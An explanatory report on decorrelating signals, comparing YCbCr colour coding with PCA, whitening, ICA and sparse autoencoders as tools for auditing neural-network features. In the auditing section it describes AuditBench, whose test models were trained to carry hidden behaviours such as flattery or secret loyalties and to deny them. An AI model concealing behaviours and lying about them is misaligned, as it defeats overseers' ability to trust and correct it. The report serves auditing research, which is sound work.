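# Decorrelating neural network activations: what the YCbCr colour transform can and cannot teach about auditing learned features

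## What do decorrelating a signal and auditing a model's features mean?

Decorrelation means transforming a set of measurements so that no two of them are linearly related. Image and video coders do this to colour. A pixel starts as amounts of red, green and blue, which mostly rise and fall together because a brighter spot has more of all three. The coder converts them into one brightness channel and two colour-difference channels, a format called YCbCr, which takes fewer bits to store.

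Neural networks also hold their information in lists of numbers that overlap in this way. Researchers have tried similar changes of axes on those lists, hoping that each new axis will stand for something a person can name. One reason is that people who examine AI models for hidden faults would like to trace a fault to its internal cause, which requires parts they can recognise.

### Activations, axes and rotations

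A neural network computes in layers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each activation has 2,304 entries.

To picture this, keep only two of the entries and plot them as a point on a sheet of paper, one across and one up. Many tokens give a cloud of points. The two lines against which you read off the position of a point are the basis. A rotation turns those lines and leaves the points where they are. Lengths and angles stay the same and no information disappears, but every point gets new coordinates. (Mirror flips count as rotations here, since they also keep lengths and angles.)

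Variance is the average squared distance from the mean along one axis, and it measures how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. Covariance is the average product of each point's signed distances from the mean along two axes. If the cloud is an ellipse leaning to the upper right, points far to the right also tend to be high, so the covariance is positive. Rotating the axes to run along the length and width of the ellipse makes the positive and negative products cancel, so the covariance becomes zero. Covariance depends on the units, so statisticians divide it by the two standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) to get the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

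Suppose two entries each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1.8 and 0.2. The total variance is still 2, but nine-tenths of it now lies along one axis, so a coder can use most of its bits there.

### Uncorrelated does not mean independent

Correlation only measures straight-line relationships. Let x take any value from −1 to 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². The average of x is 0, and so is the average of xy, because xy = x³ and its positive and negative values cancel. The covariance is therefore zero, even though x determines y completely and y determines x up to its sign.

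Two quantities are independent if knowing one gives you no information about the other, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, a standard tutorial, explain that if two quantities are independent, you can apply any function to each, and the average of the product will equal the product of the averages. Zero correlation guarantees this only for the original quantities. In the example, squaring x shows that x and y are dependent, because the average of x²y is 1/5, while the average of x² times the average of y is 1/9.

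When quantities follow a joint Gaussian distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions), zero correlation does imply independence.

### PCA, whitening and ICA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the rotation that removes all correlation and orders the new axes by variance, largest first. Coding engineers call it the Karhunen-Loève transform. PCA factors the covariance matrix, which lists every variance and covariance, as E D E^T. The columns of E are the new axes, D holds the variances along them, and the new coordinates of an activation x are E^T (x − mean).

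Whitening goes one step further and rescales every axis to unit variance:

z = D^(-1/2) E^T (x − mean)

In the example above, this means dividing by about 1.34 along the long axis and 0.45 along the short one, which leaves a cloud with the same spread in every direction. Hyvärinen and Oja write the formula with an extra E in front, which rotates the data again. White data stay white under any rotation, so whitening alone does not determine which rotation to use.

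Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses that last rotation. A sum of independent quantities usually looks more Gaussian than the quantities themselves, so ICA rotates the whitened axes until the coordinates are as non-Gaussian, and so as independent, as possible. A common measure of non-Gaussianity is excess kurtosis, which for a coordinate with mean zero and unit variance is the average of its fourth power minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that is rarely but strongly active.

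### Why single neurons are hard to read

In this report, a concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "is in French". A feature is a direction or unit in the network that someone proposes as representing something. The obvious candidate is the neuron, which is one entry of an activation in the network's own axes.

Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the now usual explanation of polysemanticity, a layer in a real network often contains both polysemantic neurons and neurons that respond to a single concept. Neurons in the first feed-forward layer of transformer language models are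 often extremely polysemantic.

Whether features line up with neuron axes also depends on where in the network you look. A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points out that inside a feed-forward block the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, so the neuron axes have a real role in the computation. The residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, has no such step. A feature there can lie in any direction, and there is no particular reason to expect it to lie on a neuron axis.

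Neurons may be polysemantic only because the features don't line up with the neurons' axes. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) store two features along perpendicular directions and rotate the code by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but rotating the code back restores one feature per neuron without losing any information. If this were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, the task would be to find the right rotation.

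Superposition is a less convenient explanation. It is the claim that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The activation is then a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

A space can have only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a network has more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, and no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. The overlap is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that each input uses only a few of them. In the smallest example that Shi and colleagues give, two on-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive value means that the first is on, and a negative value means that the second is on. The reading fails only when both are on, because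 they cancel out. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, the reading fails for one input in 10,000.

Some direct evidence suggests that concepts add up this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball, and a picture of both. The sum of the activations for the separate pictures was close to the activation for the combined one. Ten further examples supported the result, while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect. This is evidence about additivity only, since a network could add concepts together without storing more of them than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature.

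### How a sparse autoencoder works

If superposition does hold, the natural tool is one that can find more directions than there are dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a latent. For an activation x, the SAE computes the latents' strengths and then the rebuilt activation:

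a = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, the columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and the b terms are learned offsets. Training minimises this loss, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁

The squared term is the rebuilding error. The other term adds up the strengths of all the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Developers usually fix the dictionary directions at length one, because otherwise the SAE could lower the loss by shrinking every strength and lengthening the directions to match, without making anything sparser. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest latents.

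In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 latents for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, and set the number of latents active at a time to between 80 and 320. PCA on the same activations could give at most 2,304 directions, all perpendicular to each other.

### What an auditor needs from a feature

Auditing a model means examining it to find hidden or unwanted behaviour and its internal cause. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), for example, provides a test bed of 56 language models. Each was trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and also trained not to admit to it. The auditor has to work out which behaviour the model has.

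To rely on a feature in this kind of work, an auditor needs:

- a label that someone can test;
- few false alarms;
- coverage of rare behaviour;
- an effect on the model's output when someone changes the feature.

Another language model usually writes the labels. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, the labelling model is given the ten sentences that activate a feature most strongly, and the scoring step adds ten sentences that do not activate it. The study found that scores vary mainly because of choices in this pipeline, so a score means little unless you know how it was produced. *SAGE* (2025) tests a finished label in two ways. First, a language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and these should activate the feature to at least half its previous maximum. Second, a language model predicts from the label how strongly the feature will activate on each token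 of unseen text.

Some labels fail such tests. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was about web development instructions. Texts written from that label did not activate the feature at all, so the label would have misled an auditor. Texts written from a narrower label, about the programming language Dart, activated it strongly.

A feature gives a false alarm when it fires on text where its concept is absent. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a relative of the SAE, had a language model judge 25 snippets per feature against the feature's label. Ten were the snippets that activated the feature most, and fifteen were chosen at random. On average, the judge was right at least 88% of the time on each kind. That is encouraging for the strongest activations, but one would expect more mistakes among weak ones. An auditor also needs a lower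 false-alarm rate when the behaviour is rare. If a behaviour appears in one text in a thousand and its feature fires wrongly on 1% of the others, the auditor will see about ten false alarms for every real case.

A feature can also make the opposite error and miss cases its label covers. One labelled "harmful requests" may fire only on harmful requests but miss many of them, and you can't find those misses by looking at the texts that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and counted how many also activated it. Of 1,347 features that scored well for interpretability, 82 responded to half of the new texts or fewer, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. Human raters mostly could not tell the new texts that failed to activate a feature from the real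 examples.

So about 6% of apparently good features had serious gaps. That figure may be too low for an auditor's purposes, because Tian and colleagues could only test features with at least 15 examples in two million tokens, which would have excluded features for very rare behaviours.

Finally, a feature can track a concept that the network does not use. Researchers check for this by intervening on the feature. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing an SAE feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effect matches the concept and nothing else. Redundancy complicates the first question, because a network may represent the same concept in several places and barely change when one is removed.

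### Coding, recovery and auditing are separate goals

A change of axes can help with compact coding, which means rebuilding the signal well from few numbers or bits; with concept recovery, which means finding the directions along which the network stores concepts; or with auditing, which means finding faults. The measurements so far do not support treating success at one as a sign of success at the others.

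Korznikov and colleagues compared coding with recovery on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They packed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, and each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common, but an auditor may care about a rare one. SAEs are trained to reduce average error, and a feature that almost never appears adds almost nothing to it, so it makes sense that they mostly miss rare features.

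A label may accurately describe when a latent fires even if the latent is not one of the network's own features. The same researchers trained SAEs on real activations with parts held at or near random values. These scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

Codes that are equally informative can also differ greatly in how easy their dimensions are to name. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Murphy and colleagues compared two codes for word meanings. One came from singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA, and the other was sparse. The two predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. In a test of whether people could see what the words grouped under one dimension had in common, the sparse code scored 92.33% and the SVD code 46.33%.

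Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing by giving an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, different tools and counting how often it named a model's hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. SAE features gave little benefit on any type of model in the set. Part of the difficulty was that the investigator sometimes received accurate evidence from a tool but did not form the right hypothesis from it.

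## What does the YCbCr transform achieve, and how much of it is decorrelation?

The YCbCr transform changes the axes used to describe colour in an image, giving channels that need fewer bits and that a person can name. Removing correlation explains part of this. The rest comes from what engineers already knew about cameras, television sets and eyes.

### The formulas, worked through for one pixel

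The usual YCbCr formulas come from *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), a broadcasting standard better known as BT.601. It is published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

Y = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B

Cb = (B − Y) / 1.772

Cr = (R − Y) / 1.402

Y is the brightness channel, called luma. Cb and Cr are the colour-difference channels, called chroma. The divisors only adjust the scale. For example, B − Y ranges from −0.886 to 0.886, so dividing it by 1.772 gives it the same total range as Y. Eight-bit files also add 128 to Cb and Cr so that neither is negative.

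Take a beige pixel with R = 200, G = 180 and B = 160:

- Y = 59.8 + 105.7 + 18.2 = 183.7, which rounds to 184
- Cb = 128 + (160 − 183.7) / 1.772 = 114.6, which rounds to 115
- Cr = 128 + (200 − 183.7) / 1.402 = 139.6, which rounds to 140

A grey pixel would have 128 in both chroma channels, so this one is slightly less blue and slightly more red than grey. These values follow the JPEG convention, for which Hamilton's *JPEG File Interchange Format* specifies all 256 levels. In studio video, black is 16 and white is 235, and the same pixel becomes 174, 116 and 138.

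Converting the rounded JPEG values back gives 201, 180 and 161. The small error is harmless in a photograph, but it is one reason lossless coders use other transforms.

### Why YCbCr is not strictly a rotation

A rotation needs axes that are perpendicular and have length one. Written as weights on R, G and B, the three rows of the YCbCr matrix are:

| Channel | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.299 | 0.587 | 0.114 |
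| Cb | −0.169 | −0.331 | 0.500 |
| Cr | 0.500 | −0.419 | −0.081 |

Two rows are perpendicular if the products of their matching weights add up to zero. For Y and Cb the sum is −0.188, and the angle between them is 117 degrees. The angle is 104 degrees between Y and Cr and 88 degrees between Cb and Cr. The rows also have lengths between 0.62 and 0.67 instead of 1.

The weights in each chroma row add up to zero, so both rows are perpendicular to the grey line, where R = G = B. A luma row perpendicular to both would have to weight red, green and blue equally. BT.601 gives green more than half of the weight and blue about a ninth, so the transform's three rows are not mutually perpendicular.

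As a result, equal rounding errors in Y, Cb and Cr produce different amounts of error in RGB. An error of 1 in Y shifts R, G and B by 1 each, for a total squared error of 3. A same-sized error in Cb gives a total of 3.26, and one in Cr gives 2.48.

### Coding gain

Engineers compare colour transforms by their coding gain, the reduction in error at a fixed number of bits. A coder rounds each number it stores, and one more bit per number halves the rounding step, which cuts the squared error to a quarter, or by about 6 decibels (dB). The best use of a fixed supply of bits is to give more of them to channels with a larger variance. At high quality, the error then depends on the geometric mean of the variances, and for a rotation:

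coding gain = 10 log₁₀ (arithmetic mean of the variances / geometric mean of the variances)

A rotation preserves the total variance, so the arithmetic mean of the variances stays fixed. Making the variances more unequal lowers their geometric mean. In the earlier two-entry example, the rotated coordinates had variances of 1.8 and 0.2, with an arithmetic mean of 1 and a geometric mean of 0.6, so the gain is 2.2 dB. PCA, also called the Karhunen-Loève transform (KLT), gives the largest possible gain.

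To correct for a transform that isn't a rotation, you multiply each channel's variance by the squared error that a unit error in that channel causes in RGB. You then compare the geometric mean of these products with the average variance of R, G and B.

Malvar and Sullivan (2003), in *YCoCg-R*, a proposal to a video standards group, did this for 24 photographs that Kodak had released as a test set. In their covariance matrix, the variances of R, G and B average 1. The matrix implies variances of 0.96 for Y, 0.049 for Cb and 0.058 for Cr. After the correction these become 2.88, 0.159 and 0.143, with a geometric mean of 0.403, which is a gain of about 3.9 dB. Their results for several transforms were:

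| Transform | Coding gain (dB) | Squared error, with RGB = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| KLT | 4.97 | 0.32 |
| YCoCg | 4.54 | 0.35 |
| Reversible transform in JPEG 2000 | 4.31 | 0.37 |
| YCbCr with BT.601 weights | 3.92 | 0.41 |
| YCbCr with high-definition (BT.709) weights | 3.79 | 0.42 |

Malvar and Sullivan's own transform, YCoCg, uses a brightness channel (R + 2G + B)/4, an orange–blue difference and a green–purple difference. A computer can calculate it with additions and bit shifts. *Lifting-Based Reversible Color Transformations for Image Compression* reports that versions of it went into the H.264 video standard and the technology behind the JPEG XR image format.

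Malvar and Sullivan published lower figures for the same images in July 2003, such as 3.54 dB for YCbCr and 4.21 dB for YCoCg. They replaced these a month later because they had calculated them from a normalised matrix, which hides the differences in variance between red, green and blue.

Topiwala and Tu (2003) rank the transforms differently in a competing proposal, *New Invertible Integer Color Transforms Based on Lifting Steps*, listing 4.26 dB for YCbCr and 3.39 dB for the reversible version of YCoCg. The disagreement comes from their correction, which uses the lengths of the rows of the inverse matrix, although the error from a rounded channel spreads to R, G and B along a column. With column lengths, their data give about 3.98 dB for YCbCr and 4.72 dB for YCoCg, which agrees with Malvar and Sullivan's order.

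### How much correlation YCbCr removes

A gain of 3.92 dB saves about two bits per pixel at high quality. In decibels, this is roughly four-fifths of the KLT's gain, so YCbCr decorrelates fairly well, but it leaves a good deal of correlation behind. On the Kodak photographs, the correlations between red, green and blue lie between 0.80 and 0.92. Malvar and Sullivan's matrix implies that after the transform they are about −0.22 between Y and Cb, −0.12 between Y and Cr, and −0.50 between Cb and Cr.

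A transform designed only to remove correlation could easily have done better than YCbCr. Topiwala and Tu also tested the three-point discrete cosine transform, a fixed rotation whose axes are proportional to R + G + B, R − B and R − 2G + B. It reached 4.91 dB, against 4.96 dB for the KLT on the same normalised data. The main KLT axis in their calculation weights red, green and blue almost equally, at 0.57, 0.59 and 0.57. BT.601 gives blue a much smaller share, which the pixel statistics don't explain.

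Luma is meant to represent perceived brightness, so it should contain little blue, because blue light contributes little to how bright something looks. Television engineers also needed brightness in a separate channel because many homes had black-and-white sets when colour broadcasting began, and these could display the luma signal and ignore the rest. Topiwala and Tu write that such compatibility significantly motivated the older colour transforms, more than efficient compression did.

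Starosolski (2014), in *New simple and efficient color space transformations for lossless image compression*, gives statistics a larger role, saying that the designers of YCbCr started from a KLT for video data and added the requirement that one channel approximate perceived intensity. The two accounts are compatible, and in both the luma axis has its meaning because designers required it.

### When removing all the correlation makes compression worse

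Coding gain is a theoretical figure for coding each pixel separately. Starosolski tested transforms in practice with three standard lossless coders, which must reproduce every pixel exactly, on 42 images from three collections. Starosolski computed the KLT separately for each image, which gave it an advantage over any fixed transform.

The average file sizes, in bits per pixel, were:

| Transform | Average correlation left | JPEG-LS | JPEG 2000 | JPEG XR |
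|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (RGB) | 0.76 | 11.94 | 13.08 | 14.25 |
| KLT for each image | 0.001 | 10.37 | 11.26 | 12.59 |
| Reversible transform in JPEG 2000 | 0.31 | 9.67 | 10.52 | 12.00 |
| YCoCg-R | 0.32 | 9.75 | 10.56 | 12.01 |
| R, R − G, G − B | 0.37 | 9.59 | 10.45 | 11.95 |

The KLT removed almost all the correlation but still produced larger files than every simple transform in the table. The result also holds on the Kodak photographs, where the KLT has the highest theoretical gain. With JPEG-LS, it needed 10.44 bits per pixel on those images, compared with 9.60 for YCoCg-R. Starosolski's own transform, in the last row, keeps the red channel unchanged and needs only two subtractions per pixel. It leaves more correlation than the others and has the best averages in the table.

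Starosolski suggests two reasons. The relationship between the colours varies from one region of an image to another, so axes that suit the whole image may not suit any one region. Each KLT axis also mixes red, green and blue, so each new channel can contain noise from all three. A lossless coder exploits the similarity between neighbouring pixels, but it has to store noise in full because those neighbours don't predict it.

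These results show that correlation between channels is a poor guide to file size once a coder also uses other regularities in the image. They don't show that the KLT would lose in ordinary JPEG compression, because they concern lossless coding, and lossy coders discard much of the noise.

### What decorrelation finds in natural scenes

YCbCr has a readable luma axis partly because its designers required one. *Statistics of cone responses to natural images* (Ruderman, Cronin and Chiao, 1998) provides the best evidence that decorrelation can produce a brightness axis without one being specified in advance.

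The human eye's colour receptors, called cones, come in three types, which respond mainly to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Ruderman and colleagues photographed 12 scenes full of foliage in Maryland and in eastern Australia. They took 43 exposures of each scene, filtering for a different wavelength each time, to get a spectrum at every pixel. From the spectra they calculated how strongly each type of cone would respond in daylight, for 196,608 pixels in all. They then took logarithms of the responses, subtracted each image's mean and applied PCA.

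The three axes came out very close to round numbers:

- (L + M + S) / √3, which follows overall changes in light
- (L + M − 2S) / √6, which contrasts yellow with blue
- (L − M) / √2, which contrasts red with green

These resemble the brightness signal and the two opponent-colour signals that physiologists had already found in primate vision, although the method used no information about them.

The standard deviations along the axes were in the ratio 47 : 9.8 : 1, so the light axis accounts for about 96% of the total variance and the red–green axis for about 0.04%. A coder that ranked axes by variance would drop the red–green axis first. Ruderman and colleagues point out that this tiny signal may be critical for primates looking for food, so variance is a poor measure of how much an axis matters to whoever uses it.

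The result also held for patches of three by three pixels, which have 27 numbers each. When the researchers applied PCA to these patches, each of the 27 new axes was a spatial pattern in just one of the three colour directions, so none mixed brightness with colour, or blue–yellow with red–green.

The eye's cones largely determine the directions of these axes, and the scenes determine how much the signals vary along each. Ruderman and colleagues repeated the analysis on imaginary light whose spectrum fluctuated randomly at each wavelength. They found three similar axes, because the cones' sensitivities overlap in the same way whatever light reaches them. But the spread along the first two axes was almost equal, whereas in natural scenes it had differed fivefold.

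The axes also depended on choices in the analysis. The researchers considered only perpendicular axes, and they note that more general linear transforms would remove correlation in a continuum of ways. They gave the three cone types equal scales after taking logarithms, and write that the axes depend crucially on this. A different scale for the S cones, which detect changes less finely, would have produced different axes.

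The three signals were uncorrelated but still dependent. At the border of an object, all three tend to change sharply. The direction of one change doesn't predict the direction of another, so the correlation is zero, but the squared changes are correlated. ICA, which some researchers have applied to colour images, is designed to reduce this remaining dependence.

### The savings that come from the eye

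Besides decorrelation, another reason to separate brightness from colour is that people see fine detail much better in brightness. *The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* explains that the spacing between cones of any type limits resolution for brightness, so one would expect it to be much finer than for colour. Coders can therefore store chroma at a lower resolution, a technique called chroma subsampling.

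In BT.601's studio format, each line of the picture has 720 luma samples but only 360 samples each of Cb and Cr. Most JPEG files and consumer video store even less chroma, with one Cb and one Cr value for each two-by-two block of pixels. Each block then needs four luma values and two chroma values, or six numbers instead of twelve. This halves the data before compression proper begins, and most viewers notice little difference.

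This saving doesn't depend on correlation. If Cb followed Y closely, the eye would still miss the fine detail in Cb. Subsampling requires two channels that can change without changing luma, and the BT.601 formulas provide them. Raising Cb by 1 raises blue by 1.772 and lowers green by 0.344, and these changes cancel when multiplied by their luma weights.

The KLT doesn't have this property. According to Topiwala and Tu's figures, one of its two minor axes mainly contrasts green with red and blue, and a step of 1 along that axis changes luma by about 0.31. Storing this channel at half resolution would blur visible detail, even though the channel is uncorrelated with the other two.

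The savings from decorrelation and chroma subsampling overlap, so the total can't be divided cleanly between them. Subsampling halves the raw data, from 24 bits per pixel to 12, while the coding gain of YCbCr saves about two bits per pixel. This comparison overstates the benefit of subsampling, because decorrelation has already left the chroma channels with little variance and they would have taken few bits anyway. Still, much of YCbCr's usefulness for pictures comes from how people see, which no analysis of pixel statistics would have revealed.

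### What stays entangled

Some of the brightness also ends up in the chroma channels. Luma is a weighted sum of gamma-corrected values, meaning that the camera has already applied a curve that gives dark tones more of the available levels. For all but the darkest tones, ITU specifies the curve as

E = 1.099 L^0.45 − 0.099

where L is the amount of light and E is the signal. Adding up the curved values doesn't give the same result as adding up the light and then applying the curve. The two agree for greys, but for strongly coloured pixels luma understates the brightness, and the chroma channels hold the rest.

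You can see the effect where pure green meets pure magenta. Green has a luma of 0.587 and magenta 0.413, and their chroma values are exact opposites. If subsampling averages the chroma of a green pixel and a magenta pixel, the result is zero, so both pixels turn grey but keep their luma. If the display reverses the camera's curve, these greys emit about 35% and 18% of the light of white. With the same weights applied to linear light, the original colours emitted 59% and 41%. Subsampling the chroma therefore leaves a dark band along the border.

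*Daala* (2016), which describes an experimental video codec, points out that YCbCr decorrelates colour across the whole frame but leaves some correlation between the channels locally. For example, a frame might contain a bright yellow flower on dark soil and a dark yellow leaf against a pale sky. Cb falls as luma rises around the flower, but rises with luma around the leaf. These two trends can cancel over the whole frame, even though each is strong locally.

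Modern codecs make use of this. Trudeau, Egge and Barr (2017), in *Predicting Chroma from Luma in AV1*, describe the method in AV1, a royalty-free video format. For each block, the decoder:

1. takes the luma values it has already decoded, and reduces them to the chroma resolution if necessary;
2. subtracts their average;
3. multiplies the result by a factor α, which the encoder has chosen for this block and channel;
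4. adds an estimate of the block's average chroma, based on neighbouring pixels.

The predicted chroma is α × (luma − average luma) + estimated average chroma. The encoder chooses α by weighing the remaining error against the bits needed. It then sends α and the difference between the prediction and the real chroma.

Predicting chroma from luma saves bits only if the two are linearly related within blocks. Trudeau and colleagues found that it reduced the bits needed for still images by 4.87% on average, compared with AV1 without the method and at equal quality on a measure that covers both brightness and colour. The saving was 2.41% for video, 8.22% for high-definition screen recordings, and more than 20% for Minecraft footage. So YCbCr leaves a modest amount of redundancy in ordinary pictures and much more in artificial ones with flat, sharply bounded colours.

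VVC, a later video standard, has a similar tool called the cross-component linear model. Even so, *Lossless 4:2:0 Screen Content Coding Using Luma-Guided Soft Context Formation* (2025) reports that luma and chroma still share a relatively large amount of information in screen content. Its method uses the position of edges. If the pixel above or to the left predicts a pixel's luma perfectly, the same neighbour probably predicts its chroma too. In those cases, the method predicted both chroma values correctly 82.7% of the time. Correlation can miss this kind of dependence entirely, as it can with the shared borders in Ruderman and colleagues' forest scenes.

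### Why people can name these axes

The luma and chroma axes are only approximately uncorrelated and even further from independent, but it is still easy to say what they represent. People name these axes using knowledge from outside the pixel data.

Each pixel starts as three numbers from three types of sensor, and engineers know which wavelengths each type responds to. A difference between blue and luma therefore has a physical meaning before anyone looks at an image. There are also only three axes to name.

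The matrix is also fixed, so a Cb value of 115 means the same thing in every file that follows the same version of the standard. A KLT calculated for each image would have new axes each time, which someone would have to interpret. The ITU standard lists the signal values for pure colours, so you can check the labels. Blue gives the highest possible B − Y, yellow gives the lowest, and any grey gives zero.

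We also know that the viewer is a person. The luma weights describe how bright colours look to people, and anyone can display the Y channel alone and see a normal black-and-white picture. The names of the chroma channels are less precise. Cr isn't simply "redness", since hue corresponds to an angle in the Cb-Cr plane rather than to either axis. But a person can change Cr in an image, look at the result and correct the description.

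## Does removing correlation recover the separate causes of a signal?

Removing correlation generally doesn't recover the separate causes of a signal, which are the quantities that combine to produce it. For an activation, these would be the strengths of the concepts the network stores. Many different sets of axes remove correlation equally well, and the set PCA finds may not align with the causes. ICA can recover the causes because it uses more than correlation, but only under conditions that real concepts may not meet.

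### Whitening leaves the rotation open

Suppose z is white, so its covariance matrix is the identity matrix I: every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. Let Q be any rotation, which means that QQ^T = I. The covariance matrix of the rotated data is then

cov(Qz) = Q cov(z) Q^T = QQ^T = I

so Qz is white too, and variances and covariances give no reason to prefer one rotation over another.

Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, compare five common ways to choose the rotation and show that each is the best by a different criterion. Take the earlier example of two entries x₁ and x₂ with variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and assume that their means are zero. Three of the methods give:

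| Method | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Criterion or constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA whitening | 0.53x₁ + 0.53x₂ | 1.58x₁ − 1.58x₂ | Pack as much of the original variation as possible into the first coordinates |
| ZCA whitening | 1.49x₁ − 0.75x₂ | −0.75x₁ + 1.49x₂ | Stay as close as possible to the original entries |
| Cholesky whitening | 1.67x₁ − 1.33x₂ | x₂ | Use a triangular matrix, so that the last coordinate depends on one entry only |

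In every row, the two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0. The other two methods scale every entry to unit variance before applying PCA or ZCA whitening, but that scaling would change nothing here. Kessy and colleagues recommend these two methods for general use, the PCA version for compression and the ZCA version for staying close to the original data.

PCA without the rescaling leaves less choice of axes. If the variances along the axes all differ, only one set of perpendicular axes removes the correlation. If two of the variances are equal, you can rotate those two axes within their plane and the signal stays uncorrelated.

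Even when the axes are unique, they may reveal little about what produced the data. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) gives an example from photography. If the correlation between two pixels depends only on their relative position, sine waves are always a valid set of principal axes. Photographs of forests and photographs of streets could therefore share the same axes and differ only in the variances along them.

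### What PCA does with two concepts that occur together

Suppose a network stores two concepts, A and B, along perpendicular directions. Each has strength 1 when present and 0 when absent. Each is present in 20% of inputs, and both are present in 10%.

- The variance of each is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.
- Their covariance is 0.1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.06.

The network's own directions already give each concept its own axis. But the concepts are correlated, so PCA rotates away from those directions. Because the variances are equal, it rotates by 45 degrees and returns:

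- the sum, (a + b)/√2, with variance 0.16 + 0.06 = 0.22;
- the difference, (a − b)/√2, with variance 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10.

| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B only | 10% | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Both | 10% | 1.41 | 0 |

The sum resembles a luma axis and the difference a chroma axis. These axes suit a coder that keeps only one number per input, because keeping the sum leaves an average squared error of 0.10, whereas keeping A and using it to predict B leaves about 0.14.

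But neither axis corresponds to a single concept. If an auditor treated any positive sum as a sign of A, a third of the flagged inputs would be false alarms. Using a positive difference instead would give no false alarms, but it would miss half of the inputs that contain A.

The two new coordinates are uncorrelated but far from independent. The difference is 0 when the sum is 0 or 1.41, and nonzero when the sum is 0.71. Mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, is 0.09 bits for A and B but 0.72 bits for their sum and difference. PCA therefore removed the correlation but made the dependence about eight times larger.

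A weaker correlation wouldn't help, because when the variances are equal, PCA rotates the axes by 45 degrees for any nonzero correlation. PCA does better when the variances differ greatly. If the network stored B at half the strength, the axes would turn by only 13 degrees, and the main axis would mostly follow A.

Overlapping directions cause the same problem even for independent concepts. If A and B were independent and equally variable, but stored along directions 60 degrees apart, PCA would again return their sum and difference.

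Träuble, Creager and colleagues found a similar mixture in neural networks. For *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), they trained 4,260 models, most of them designed to compress an image into a few independent numbers and rebuild it. In one set of simple 3D scenes, they made object size and viewing angle strongly correlated. Of the 180 models trained on those scenes, the one that separated the factors best still mixed size and angle in two of its numbers. One number followed the main line of the correlation, and the other followed a smaller variation roughly perpendicular to it.

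Träuble and colleagues also explain why training favours the mixture. If a model had separate, independent numbers for foot length and body height, it would produce tall people with tiny feet more often than they appear in the data. The researchers prove that a model of this kind can match correlated data perfectly only if it mixes the factors. They were able to realign the numbers after training, using a small set of labelled examples.

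### How independence determines the rotation

ICA starts from the assumption that the data are a linear mixture:

x = As

Here s lists the causes and each column of the matrix A is the direction along which one cause appears in the data. The theorem behind the method comes from Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*. You can recover the causes from x alone if:

- A has an inverse, so there are as many dimensions as causes;
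- the causes are independent of each other;
- at most one of them is Gaussian.

The order, sign and scale of the causes remain unknown. For example, doubling a cause and halving its column in A leaves x unchanged. Because the sign is unknown, an auditor would have to work out whether high or low values on an axis mean that a concept is present.

Whitened data differ from the causes only by a rotation. If you scale each cause to variance 1, the causes are white too, and the only linear transforms that turn white data into white data are rotations.

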